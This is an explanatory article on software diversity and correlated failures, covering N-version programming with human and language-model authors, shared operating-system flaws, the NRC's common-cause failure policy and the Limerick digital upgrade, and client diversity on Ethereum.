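Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller refined the model in 1989. Eckhardt and Lee had assumed that difficulty is the same for everyone, but an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. If two teams deliberately use different methods, A and B, the variance gives way to a covariance:

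probability that both fail = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance can also be negative. If method A fails only on one set of inputs and method B only on another, the two versions never fail together, which is better than independence. Some pairs of faults behaved this way in an experiment Bishop took part in. When one program was wrong it always gave 1, and when the other was wrong it always gave 0, so at least one of them was right on every input. But this was a lucky accident of those two faults. Littlewood and Miller's result shows that the goal is methods with different weak points, but it doesn't provide a way to find them.

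### Flaws that operating systems share

The programming experiments drew their inputs at random, whereas an attacker looks for the worst input. In the example above, a random search would need about 10,000 tries to find an input that defeats both versions. An attacker who knows which 1% of inputs programmers find hard would need about 100. For security, it is therefore more useful to ask whether two systems share any exploitable flaw than how often they fail together.

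Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, searched 18 years of records in NIST's public National Vulnerability Database for flaws shared among 11 operating systems. They were considering a service that runs on several replicas and keeps working as long as an attacker controls only a few of them. They found that several combinations of systems had few vulnerabilities in common, and concluded that a careful choice could avoid most shared flaws. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2018) reports that the data contained 2,270 vulnerabilities and that the best set of four was OpenBSD, Debian, Solaris and Windows 2003, whichever type of vulnerability mattered most.

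Hernandez-Castro and Rossman also describe a study by Jin Han and colleagues of more than 6,000 vulnerabilities published in 2007. The study examined whether an organisation could detect intrusions by running different off-the-shelf products side by side, and the results were encouraging.

This supports diversity more than the programming experiments do. A plausible reason is that students working from one specification solve the same small problem, whereas operating systems differ in design, features and history. That is closer to what Littlewood and Miller had in mind.

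The database, however, contains only reported flaws, and an attacker planning to strike several systems at once would prefer unreported ones. If researchers don't always test a bug found in one system on the others, the database will also miss some shared flaws. The result also holds for several combinations of systems, not all, so a buyer who picks a second system without checking may get much less protection.

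### Common components in different products

Two products can also share a flaw because they contain the same code. Most programs use libraries, collections of ready-made functions for common tasks. In September 2023, Chrome and Firefox both needed urgent patches for a single flaw in libwebp, a library for displaying images that both browsers used, although their makers had written the browsers separately. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) had given these two browsers and Internet Explorer as an example of the diversity that market competition produces.

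A small shared component can undo most of the benefit of diversity. In the earlier example of four independent platforms, the yearly chance of losing all four was 0.01%. If all four also contain the same library, and that library has a 1% yearly chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of losing all four rises to at least 1%, a hundred times higher. Adding more platforms that contain the library would not bring the chance below 1%.

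To measure diversity, Hernandez-Castro and Rossman borrow a formula from ecology, the effective number of species. If the shares of the population are p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equally common systems score 4, and a population in which one system dominates scores little more than 1. In June 2013 Windows ran on 91.5% of desktop computers, Apple's system on 7.2% and Linux on 1.3%, which gives a score of 1.39. The score depends on what counts as a different species, and it rises to 3.97 if every version of each system is treated as an unrelated one. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman think the truth is probably much nearer the lower figure, since successive versions share millions of lines of code.

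The 500 fastest supercomputers scored 1.27, even lower than desktops. This was because nearly all of them ran Linux, although no company had locked their owners in.

### When a more diverse network is less secure

Adding versions of a program can make a network easier to attack even when the versions have no flaws in common. Chen and colleagues simulated a company with three servers and ten groups of 200 office machines. They compared a network with one version of everything to networks with several versions of the applications, the libraries, the operating systems or all three. Each office machine ran a browser, an e-mail program, a file-sharing program and a word processor. An attacker from outside broke into some machines and then tried to move to others.

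Diversity did not always help, because an added version could be worse than the original. Suppose a well-made mail program has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and a company moves half its staff to one with a 50% chance. The expected share of vulnerable machines rises from 10% to 30%. An attacker can also get into the company through the weaker half, as Schneier warned.

In the simulation, an attacker who can exploit a flaw in a library function takes over any application that calls that function, however well that application is written. Where diversity helped, it helped more when it covered applications, libraries and operating systems together than when it covered only one layer. Chen and colleagues also found that assuming vulnerabilities were independent exaggerated the effort an attacker would need.

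The two most effective defences in the simulation did not require diversity. One was either having fewer flaws or keeping exploits for them out of attackers' hands, and the other was blocking all unauthorised connections and function calls. The simulation relies on many invented figures, such as a 5% chance that an application calls any given function of a library it uses, so it shows that diversity can backfire but not how often it does in real companies.

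### Versions written by language models

For decades, N-version programming was too expensive for all but a few industries. Language models have made extra versions cheap to write, so the remaining question is whether the versions contain different errors.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models from several companies, working through five coding tools, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests.

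The other versions did not fail independently. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, where independence predicts 115. Comparing this excess with the students' 1,255 against 127 understates how strongly the agents' failures were correlated. One very poor program failed 10,469 times and accounts for roughly 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Within a single language, the excess was between 17-fold and 155-fold.

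Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle is often enough. If the points lie almost on a straight line, the circle through them is very large, while the smallest circle that contains them is only as wide as the distance between the outer two. Agents from different companies made this error in all three languages. In 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

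Ron and colleagues nevertheless call the method useful, because two-out-of-three voting reduced the average from 387 failures in a million to 131. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Voting eliminated nearly all the failures that were peculiar to one program, but almost none of those that came from the common mistake when a majority of the group shared it.

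*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with weaker models. Twelve models attempted 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. On average, a single program solved a problem completely 88% of the time, and a vote among five programs did so 91%. This improvement was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure fell to 24%. Using different programming languages helped a little, but rewording the request hardly helped.

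Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that programs that fail in different ways can share a fault. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, which is bad for security because attackers often try such inputs first. No combination of models beat the best single model. The strongest pair reached 97%, while one of its members reached 98% alone.

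### Whether different models make different mistakes

Studies of other tasks have also found that different language models tend to fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions that all of them got wrong. If all available models fail on the same 5% of questions, no scheme for choosing among their answers can be right more than 95% of the time. Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models put the rate of these shared failures several times too low.

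It is less clear whether better models will be more diverse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests if they were more accurate or came from the same developer. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming study, however, the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, apparently because the weaker ones all made the same simple errors, such as using a method that was too slow. The studies measured different things, so both may be right.

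Using models from different companies may add little useful diversity. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied what happens when two models judge the same statements, as they might if one were checking the other's work. If both accept a false statement, the error goes unnoticed. Using signals from inside 15 models, they found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the signals were read another way. As in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, joint error has two parts, one from each model's own error rate and one from correlation. A modest cut in correlation changes only the second part, so a more accurate checker may help more than a less related one.

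For security flaws, the evidence is mixed. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models given identical requests for small automation programs produced largely the same vulnerabilities, and only three vulnerabilities were unique to one model. But *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that each model tended to repeat its own flaws across different kinds of application. A list of one model's typical flaws predicted the flaws in that model's programs much better than those in another's.

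These habits suggest that mixing models could remove some common flaws. They also make the model a hidden common component. Two companies that have never shared code may have the same vulnerability because the same model wrote both their programs, and an attacker who knows which model they used can guess where to look.

Cheap versions may be more valuable for testing than for voting. A developer can run several on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement before releasing any of them. Bishop and his colleagues tested three versions of a reactor protection program this way and found 31 of the 33 known faults. The method works best when the developer investigates even if only one version disagrees, since the majority can be wrong. If all the versions make the same mistake, they will agree, and the comparison won't reveal it.

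## Nuclear plant protection: a regulator that required diversity

A nuclear reactor has an automatic protection system that monitors quantities such as pressure and water level. If they reach dangerous levels, it shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling. In 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that anyone who wanted to run such a system on computers had to analyze what would happen if the software failed everywhere at once. If such a failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different way to perform that function.

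### Why redundant channels were no longer enough

Protection systems have several channels, each with its own sensors and electronics, which vote on whether to act. This works well if the channels fail one at a time. In the older analog systems they usually did, because the causes that could affect every channel, such as corrosion or wear, acted slowly. Wyman and Johnson observe in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that shared hardware failures are often spread out in time, which gives staff a chance to find the first failure before the last one occurs. A software error gives no such warning, because identical programs that receive the same readings will fail at the same moment, as the two guidance units on Ariane 5 did.

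Designers using computers are also tempted to combine functions that used to have separate equipment, so one error can disable more of them. According to the National Academies, by 1992 the NRC's staff wanted every applicant to treat software design errors as credible causes of common failure, even if the applicant promised to write good software.

### The 1993 policy

The staff proposed a policy in a paper called SECY-93-087, and the commissioners approved a revised version that July. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* sets out four points:

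1. The applicant must assess whether the design is vulnerable to common-cause failure.
2. The applicant must take each event in the plant's safety analysis, such as a broken pipe, assume that the common failure happens too, and calculate the result.
3. If the failure could disable a safety function, a diverse means must perform that function or another one that will do. The applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to affect it.
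4. The control room must have displays and controls, independent of the safety computers, that let operators start the critical safety functions by hand.

The commissioners relaxed the staff's proposal. They let applicants use realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions, because a common-mode failure during an accident is worse than anything the plant has to be designed for. They also allowed backups that were not fully safety-grade, provided their quality was good enough for the job.

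*Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) sets limits on how much radiation may escape. For disturbances expected during a plant's lifetime, such as losing outside power, the release must stay within 10% of the legal dose limit. For accidents not expected in that time, it may reach the full limit, but the containment must hold. A plant that can meet these limits without its safety computers needs no new backup. The policy therefore requires diversity only where its absence would be dangerous, whereas the 50% cap proposed in 2003 would have applied whatever the computers were doing.

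### How different is different enough?

Preckshot's guide, which the NRC published as NUREG/CR-6303, distinguishes six kinds of diversity.

| Kind | What differs |
|---|---|
| Human | The people who design, install or maintain the systems |
| Design | The approach to the problem, in hardware or software |
| Software | The programs, written by separate teams |
| Functional | The physical action, such as inserting control rods or injecting boron |
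| Signal | The measurement that triggers the action, such as pressure or neutron levels |
| Equipment | The hardware |

A reviewer first divides the protection system into blocks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures will not spread to other equipment. Two programs on one computer normally belong to the same block, because only the operating system separates them, and it may also fail. The reviewer then decides which blocks are alike enough to fail together.

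Different brand names are weak evidence of diversity because, as Preckshot warns, two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under different labels. His guide ranks two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer above the same design from two manufacturers. Among design differences, it ranks a change of technology, such as analog instead of digital, above a change of architecture. He is also doubtful about software diversity, and cites Knight and Leveson's finding that separate programmers make similar mistakes.

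Mays, Muhlheim and colleagues later studied how nuclear and other industries had combined these kinds of diversity. Their report, NUREG/CR-7007, groups the combinations by how much the technologies differ: analog and digital, two distinct digital technologies, or two architectures within one technology. It helps an applicant choose a form of diversity but does not specify when a system needs it.

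A reviewer can check who made a chip or which compiler a team used, but not whether two teams misunderstood the same requirement. Functional and signal diversity are valuable for this reason. An error in how one program evaluates pressure matters less if another system can shut down the reactor when neutron flux rises.

### A digital system and its backup at Limerick

Constellation, which owns the two-reactor Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, applied in 2022 to replace several analog safety systems with one digital plant protection system. The main part has four channels and runs on Common Q, a Westinghouse computer platform. The backup, called the diverse protection system, runs on a different platform, Ovation. *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) also lists Ovation for the plant's non-safety controls.

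The NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) describes how Constellation assumed that the Common Q software had failed completely and went through the events in the plant's safety analysis one by one. About a dozen, such as a dropped fuel cask, needed no action from the protection system. In about two dozen others, including broken steam pipes, the remaining automatic controls and instruments were enough. In one case, too much water flowed into the reactor, and operators also had to open relief valves by hand. Where the analysis relied on operators, they had at least ten minutes before they needed to act. They could also shut the reactor down with buttons whose wiring bypassed the software.

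Constellation also had to consider software that acts when it should not. It analysed ten false commands, such as opening relief valves or starting emergency cooling, and all ten required operators to respond. The designers had divided the functions among separate processors, so Constellation assumed that an error would affect the same processor in all four channels but leave the other processors working.

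### The cost of a second system

Constellation (2026) puts the cost of modernising Limerick at $167 million. The Department of Energy's *DOE Awards $50 Million in Cost-Share with Exelon Generation* (2021) announced public support for the work. These figures cover the whole project, so they do not show what the diverse backup cost. The backup was probably a small part of the total, because the plant was using Ovation for other controls anyway.

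The requirement's greater drawback may have been that it discouraged upgrades and so kept old equipment in service longer. Thomas and Scarola (2018), in *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, call the approval of digital equipment a major impediment to replacing obsolete analog systems, and single out common-cause failure as a difficult issue. According to *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024), companies were also reluctant to be the first to try the NRC's newer, streamlined review.

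The nuclear industry also complains that diverse systems add complexity, take staff away from more important work, and still miss some causes of common failure. A second system can also cause unnecessary shutdowns. Suppose each of two systems has an independent 5% chance per year of shutting the reactor down needlessly. If either can shut it down alone, the chance of at least one needless shutdown in a year is 9.75%. In return, the reactor goes unprotected only if both systems fail to act when needed. If a shutdown required both systems to trigger, there would be almost no needless shutdowns, but a failure in either system could prevent a necessary one.

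For a reactor the choice is fairly easy. A missed shutdown resembles a false approval and may release radiation, whereas a needless shutdown resembles a lock-out and mostly costs money. But some false commands can do harm. If one opens a relief valve, coolant escapes, so the NRC treats such commands as events that could start an accident. At Limerick, the backup would send a false command that might interfere with the main system only if several of its components failed at random.

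### Alternatives to a diverse backup

In August 2022 the NRC's staff asked the commissioners to relax the policy. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, wrote that the 1993 policy had worked but left no room for risk analysis. It required a diverse backup wherever a common failure could disable an important safety function, however small the risk. The proposal, SECY-22-0076, kept this option but would also let an applicant show that the failure added little risk, or that measures other than diversity were enough to prevent it or limit its effects.

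Dorman acknowledged that there was too little experience to estimate reliably how often digital systems suffer common-cause failures. The staff would therefore not accept a calculation which argued that good design made failure less likely, so an important system needed no backup. Instead, an applicant could assume a deliberately high probability of failure and calculate how much the plant's risk would rise.

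Suppose an event that requires the digital system happens once in a hundred years, and other equipment and operators would prevent damage to the reactor core nine times out of ten. If the software fails in one such event in a thousand, it adds a yearly risk of core damage of

1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in a million.

Under its general guidance, the NRC considers increases below about that level very small. But if the software fails in one event in ten, the added risk is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as much. The method is safe only if the assumed probability is higher than the true one, which is hard to establish without failure data.

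The commissioners approved the proposal in May 2023 but allowed more flexibility on manual controls than their staff had recommended. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, had asked for risk analysis to apply to the fourth point as well. The staff thought this impractical because operators without independent controls could not step in when the computers failed. The commissioners nevertheless added a sentence allowing a different approach if the plant had "a commensurate level of safety" (NRC, *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*). *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) put the new policy into effect.

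### The component that both Limerick systems needed

At Limerick, the main system and its backup use different computers, but both send commands to many valves and pumps through the same type of device, the component interface module. If a design fault disabled all these modules, neither system could operate that equipment. Separately written browsers that contain the same image library have the same weakness.

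Constellation argued that the modules would not fail together. They run no software, because their logic is built into configurable chips. In July 2025, the NRC's staff were still not convinced. The NRC's *Options Available to Constellation to Address the Limerick Proposed Plant Protection System* (2025) lists nine options, including redesigning the module, keeping directly wired manual controls, using the new risk-informed route, and making the backup bypass the modules, as it does at the Vogtle 3 and 4 reactors.

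Constellation chose to rely mainly on testing. It had simulated the chip's logic in 2015 and did so again in 2025, and it said the second simulation covered every combination of inputs. It also used a verification tool to check that the circuit matched the logic it had tested. The NRC found gaps in this evidence. The simulations had left out some inputs, and nobody had tested how a finished chip responded to unexpected inputs. The staff also rejected the claim that the module was simple.

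The NRC still approved the design on 2 January 2026. It judged that testing had made a common failure much less likely, that alarms would reveal one promptly, and that operators could respond by other means, some of them outside the control room. The NRC applied the 2023 policy, but its argument was qualitative and relied partly on a reduction in the probability of failure that nobody had quantified.

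The approval is reasonable if operators have enough time and can reach the equipment, but it gives weaker protection than a backup that does not need the modules. Vogtle shows that such a backup was possible.

### What the NRC had to inspect

The NRC calls Limerick the first operating plant it has authorised to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one. The review took more than three years, and Constellation sent 30 supplementary letters. NRC staff examined circuit diagrams and watched a simulator demonstration of how operators would learn that modules had failed. The NRC also inspected Westinghouse's development work during four separate weeks in 2025.

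The equipment Westinghouse had tested was not exactly what it would deliver. The staff noted 51 differences that needed further evaluation, and 68 anomalies in tests of electromagnetic interference. As a condition of the licence, they required Constellation to finish testing critical components for resistance to earthquakes, heat and interference before restarting each reactor with the new system.

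The NRC and the industry are still debating which failures an applicant has to consider. The NRC planned to use a February 2026 workshop to discuss with the Nuclear Energy Institute how to define "credible, realistic failures" and how to shorten licensing reviews (NRC, 2026). A narrower definition would reduce the need for diversity without further change to the policy.

In its *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time* (2026), submitted in July, Constellation also asked to use calculated risk to decide how long parts of the new system may stay out of service. It had gone back to fixed time limits while it updated the design and its risk model. The request leaves out four functions that the model does not cover.

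Better failure data would help with both debates. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, searched two databases of events at nuclear plants and recommended adding digital failures to the NRC's regular data collection. To estimate failure rates for digital devices as they do for pumps and valves, analysts still need better records of which device failed, why it failed and how long it had run.

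## Ethereum: a network that asks its operators to run different software

Ethereum is a public financial ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Its developers can ask operators to choose different software, but nobody can require it, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse to license a plant whose safety systems are too alike. But the network's financial penalties are larger for operators who fail together than for those who fail alone. Ethereum is a hard test for diversity because its different programs must reach the same result on every transaction, every few seconds, while Windows and Linux computers can work side by side without having to agree.

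### Validators, clients and finality

Ethereum's ledger is a chain of blocks, each containing a batch of transactions. Validators determine which blocks join the chain. Anyone can run a validator by depositing at least 32 ether (ETH), the network's currency, as a stake. In each 12-second slot, one validator proposes a block. Every validator also votes once per epoch (32 slots, or 6.4 minutes) for the block it identifies as the latest correct one.

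A stretch of the chain becomes final once validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for it, normally after about two epochs. Reversing it after that would mean forfeiting a large part of all the stake, so an exchange can treat a payment in it as permanent.

To do this work, each validator needs two programs, called clients. An execution client carries out transactions and checks the results, and a consensus client handles the votes. Separate teams write several clients of each type from a common specification. *Client diversity*, a page on Ethereum's website, recommends that no client run on a third or more of the network.

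### The one-third and two-thirds thresholds

The effect of a faulty client depends on its share of the stake and on what goes wrong.

| Share of stake using the client | If the client stops working | If the client accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one third | The others continue to finalise blocks | The others finalise the correct chain |
| Between one third and two thirds | Finality stops | The chain splits and neither side becomes final |
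| More than two thirds | Finality stops | The wrong chain becomes final |

Ethereum can still reach finality if a client with 30% of the stake fails, because the other 70% is enough, but not if a client with 40% fails. In the second case, blocks may still appear, but no new payment is certain. This halt in finality is a kind of lock-out, whereas finalizing an invalid block is a false approval.

With four equally common clients, two would have to fail together to stop finality, and three to finalise an invalid block. In the earlier example of four independent platforms, the chance that at least two had a fatal flaw in the same year was about 5%, and the chance for at least three was 0.37%. If one client had more than two thirds of the stake, it could cause either failure alone, so the risk of each would be 10%. For accidental bugs, having four clients reduces the risk more than these figures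 show, because they count flaws in the same year, and two clients seldom break in the same hour.

Users of a client that has finalised a wrong chain can't rejoin the correct one simply by installing a repaired version. Their validators have signed votes for the wrong chain, and new votes for the correct one would contradict them. The network treats contradictory votes as cheating and takes part of the validator's deposit, a penalty called slashing. Users can instead withdraw the deposit and start again, but this is slow and expensive.

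Holesky, a test network with no real money at stake, came close to this outcome in February 2025. According to Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, three execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, accepted an invalid block because they had the same wrong address in their settings, even though they were written separately. Together they ran on more than two thirds of the network. Developers corrected the address quickly, but the votes for the bad block remained, and Holesky went without finality for a long time. Sigma Prime, which makes the consensus client Lighthouse, had to add a command that told Lighthouse to ignore the bad block. Lighthouse's store of data not yet finalized grew from about 20 gigabytes to over a terabyte.

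### A price on failing together

Slashing costs more when more validators are at fault. Apart from a small fixed penalty, the formula is

loss = deposit × 3 × share of all stake slashed in the surrounding weeks,

up to the whole deposit. A validator with 32 ETH loses about 1 ETH if 1% of the stake is slashed, 9.6 ETH if 10% is, and everything if a third or more is. The reasoning is that a lone contradictory vote is probably an operator's mistake, while a great many at once may be an attack.

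A validator that is merely absent misses its rewards and pays a small penalty. But when finality has been missing for more than four epochs, an "inactivity leak" begins to drain the deposits of absent validators, and the losses grow with the square of time. Finality can resume once the validators still voting hold two thirds of the remaining stake. If 40% of the stake stays absent, the leak has to remove a quarter of that 40%, which leaves 60 parts voting out of 90. If 50% stays absent, the leak has to remove half of the absent stake.

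These rules penalise correlated failures without anyone having to know which client a validator runs. Enforcing the 50% cap proposed in 2003 would have required knowing what software was in use. Geer complained that companies pass risk to others when they standardise, and the penalties make operators bear some of that risk themselves.

### Four faults on the live network

| Date | Clients at fault | Estimated share | Lowest participation | Finality |
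|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–12 May 2023 | Prysm and Teku | Prysm 33–38% | 30.7% | Lost twice |
| 6 January 2024 | Besu | Under 33% | Not reported | Continued |
| 21 January 2024 | Nethermind | 8% | About 91% | Continued |
| 4 December 2025 | Prysm | About 31% in October | 75% | Continued |

The faults of May 2023 began when some validators sent votes for an old block. The votes were valid, but to check them the consensus client Prysm had to reconstruct earlier states of the ledger, often the same one several times, and the machines running it ran out of capacity. According to *Mainnet postmortems* by Offchain Labs, the company that makes Prysm, finality returned after about 25 minutes on the first evening and about an hour on the second.

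Prysm's share was too small to explain participation of only 30.7%. Its developers put the share at 33%, and Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU* put it at 37.6% of nodes. Thiery (2023), in *Cascading Network Effects on Ethereum's Finality*, reports that Teku, another consensus client, also struggled with the same votes. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs written by different people had trouble with the same difficult inputs.

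Lighthouse discarded the old votes and kept working. Offchain Labs admits that this was the better method on the day, but points out that it would have made things worse if the network had really been divided, because nodes need such votes to compare the rival chains. Having both methods in use is valuable for exactly this reason, since they have different weak points. (Lighthouse was not blameless. When its execution client doesn't respond, it goes on voting for an old block, which is the behaviour that overwhelmed Prysm.)

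For the network to keep finality, Prysm and Teku's combined share had to be below a third, because both clients failed on the same votes. *Ethereum Finality Hiccup a 'Fire Drill' That 'Could Have Been Avoided'* reports that some operators told Blockworks it would have been enough for no single consensus client to exceed a third, but that limit is sufficient only if clients fail separately.

An attacker may have triggered the fault in the execution client Besu. In December 2023, somebody on a test network created, destroyed and re-created a contract (a program stored on the ledger) within one transaction, which made Besu record the change wrongly and halt. The Besu team suspected malice and quickly released a fix, but its tests missed the part of the code that live validators use. On 6 January 2024, a newly funded account did something similar on the main network, and about 70% of Besu nodes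 stopped, according to Hyperledger, the open-source project that hosts Besu. Finality continued because Besu had less than a third of the network. In 2016, before Ethereum had validators, attackers slowed Geth by making it read from disk tens of thousands of times per block. Nodes running other clients kept the network going while Geth's developers repaired it.

Two weeks after the Besu fault, recent versions of Nethermind began to reject blocks that other clients accepted. Figment's *Navigating the Nethermind Execution Client Issue* (2024) reports that participation fell to about 91% and recovered to around 99% after a fix came within hours. The drop is close to the 8.2% share that CryptoRank gives for Nethermind.

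Prysm's fault in December 2025 resembled its fault of 2023. A code change had made it reconstruct old states again, and test networks had run the new code for a month without receiving the votes that triggered the problem. Over about four and a half hours, validators missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and participation fell to eight percentage points above the level needed for finality. Offchain Labs estimates the missed rewards at 382 ETH, over four times the total loss in 2023, mainly because this fault lasted longer. Comparing the two faults is about as close to an experiment as a live network offers, because the same client failed in nearly the same way, but in 2025 enough validators running other clients kept voting for the network to continue finalizing blocks.

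### Flaws that AI tools found in 2026

Early in 2026 the security company Octane used an AI tool to find a flaw in Nethermind. A single malformed transaction could have made Nethermind validators miss their turns to propose blocks for as long as the transaction stayed in circulation. DL News reports that nearly 40% of validators were exposed, but developers patched the flaw before anyone used it. The same flaw would have mattered much less two years earlier, when Nethermind's share was 8%, so a client that operators adopt to reduce their dependence on Geth can itself become a danger as its share grows.

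The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, has also been using AI agents to search for flaws. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes one the agents found in the networking code of consensus clients, which let an outsider crash a node remotely. OSV's *GHSA-xqmp-fxgv-xvq5* (2026) places the flaw in a library for the programming language Rust, so separately written Rust clients, such as Lighthouse and Grandine, can share it.

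All validators also have to use the same signature scheme, whichever client they run. In December 2026 Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin said the mathematics behind it was no longer in a "comfortable security range" and might be within reach of a state attacker, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026). If he is right, adding clients would not help, because even bug-free clients would accept forged votes.

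### Why operators cluster on one client

In January 2024, 84% of validators ran Geth, well above the two-thirds threshold. Coinbase, one of the largest operators, said that Geth was the only execution client to have met its technical requirements since 2020 (Cointelegraph, 2024) and that many other operators had reached the same conclusion (Blockworks). After the Besu and Nethermind faults, critics asked what would happen if Geth failed, and Coinbase announced that it would add a second client. By October 2025, Geth's share had fallen to 41%.

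Meanwhile the consensus clients went the other way. These are the most common clients in a mid-2026 count, Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics*:

| Execution client | Share of nodes | Consensus client | Share of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geth | 39.5% | Lighthouse | 54.7% |
| Nethermind | 27.2% | Prysm | 21.2% |
| Reth | 14.6% | Teku | 9.3% |
| Besu | 11.5% | Nimbus | 6.3% |
| Erigon | 4.7% | Lodestar | 4.1% |

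The table counts nodes, and one node may serve a single validator or thousands. *Data Methodology*, a page on how researchers estimate the shares, explains that nobody can be certain which client a validator runs. Offchain Labs cites an estimate of over 56% for Lighthouse in December 2025. Data Always (2025), in *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot*, found that validators using only Lighthouse had about 45% of the slots visible to one relay, a service that passes blocks to validators. Counting every setup that might include Lighthouse raised this to 69%. All the estimates are above a third, so one fault in Lighthouse could stop finality, but they don't settle how close Lighthouse's share is to two thirds.

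Staying with the popular client can be a reasonable financial choice. Suppose an operator thinks there is one chance in a thousand each year that the dominant client will finalise a wrong chain and cost each of the operator's validators its full 32 ETH deposit. The expected loss is 0.032 ETH per validator a year. If a validator earns 3% a year on its deposit, or 0.96 ETH, missing 3.3% more of its rewards because of a less common client would cost the same. The operator would notice those missed rewards every month, even if the dominant client never failed.

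Actual penalties have done little to change this calculation, since few operators would replace working software to avoid such small losses. The faults in May 2023 led to no slashing and about 28 ETH in penalties across the whole network. Including missed rewards, the loss was less than 0.00015 ETH per validator, or roughly a quarter of a dollar at the time.

Offering operators a real alternative also takes effort. LambdaClass' *Six months of ethrex in production* describes how several projects that make setup tools each had to write and maintain their own support for ethrex, a new execution client. Ethernodes found 32 ethrex nodes among 5,661.

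Some operators avoid choosing a single client by connecting a validator to several and having it vote only when enough of them agree, which is a small-scale form of joint approval. Software for spreading one validator over several machines also makes diversity possible, but doesn't ensure that operators use different clients. Data Always looked at slots whose validators advertised such software, and in 38% of them the relay detected only one consensus client.

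### The costs of several clients

Running several clients means paying several teams, each of which has to implement every change to the rules. The ten clients in the table make 25 pairs of execution and consensus client, and every pair has to work. *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* lists bugs client by client over the fifteen months around a single upgrade. It doesn't show how much faster one team would have been, but the other clients can't safely switch to new rules until the slowest important client is ready.

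Security work also multiplies, because every client team needs people who can check vulnerability reports. The Teku team deals with roughly 100 reports in a typical year, and the number has climbed sharply as AI systems have become better at finding flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* (2026). Baxevanis found that most of the flaws the AI agents suggested were wrong, duplicates or out of scope, and that checking them took far more work than generating them.

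Clients can also fail by disagreeing, even when all of them are running. On Kintsugi, an earlier test network, a program that generates unusual inputs produced an invalid block. Nethermind and Besu accepted it because they lacked the necessary check. According to *Kintsugi incident report*, the network split into three parts: nodes with the invalid block, nodes without it, and nodes that followed the chain without checking it.

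Clients can disagree about a block's size as well as its validity. Clients on the main network had different limits on the size of messages passed between execution and consensus clients, so some nodes could have accepted a large block that was too big for others. Van der Wijden, Wahrstätter and Jayanthi (2024) disclosed in *Sepolia Incident* that this threat existed from the introduction of validators until an upgrade in March 2024. Each limit was sensible by itself, so this could have happened without any client being badly written.

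However, switching to a second client can be the quickest way to fix a failing node. During the December 2025 upgrade, one operator's Nethermind nodes kept rejecting a valid block, even after downloading the whole chain again. Lido's *Fusaka Fork Downtime* reports that the operator switched half of them to Geth, which took about six hours to catch up.

### Bitcoin's case for a single client

Bitcoin's developers have mostly drawn the opposite conclusion. Its founder, Satoshi Nakamoto, wrote in 2010 that a second implementation would be a menace to the network, and most nodes still run one program, Bitcoin Core, or a close variant of it. The usual reason, given in Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Core vs Alternative Implementations Explained* (2026), is that another client may behave differently from Bitcoin Core in some rare case and split the network.

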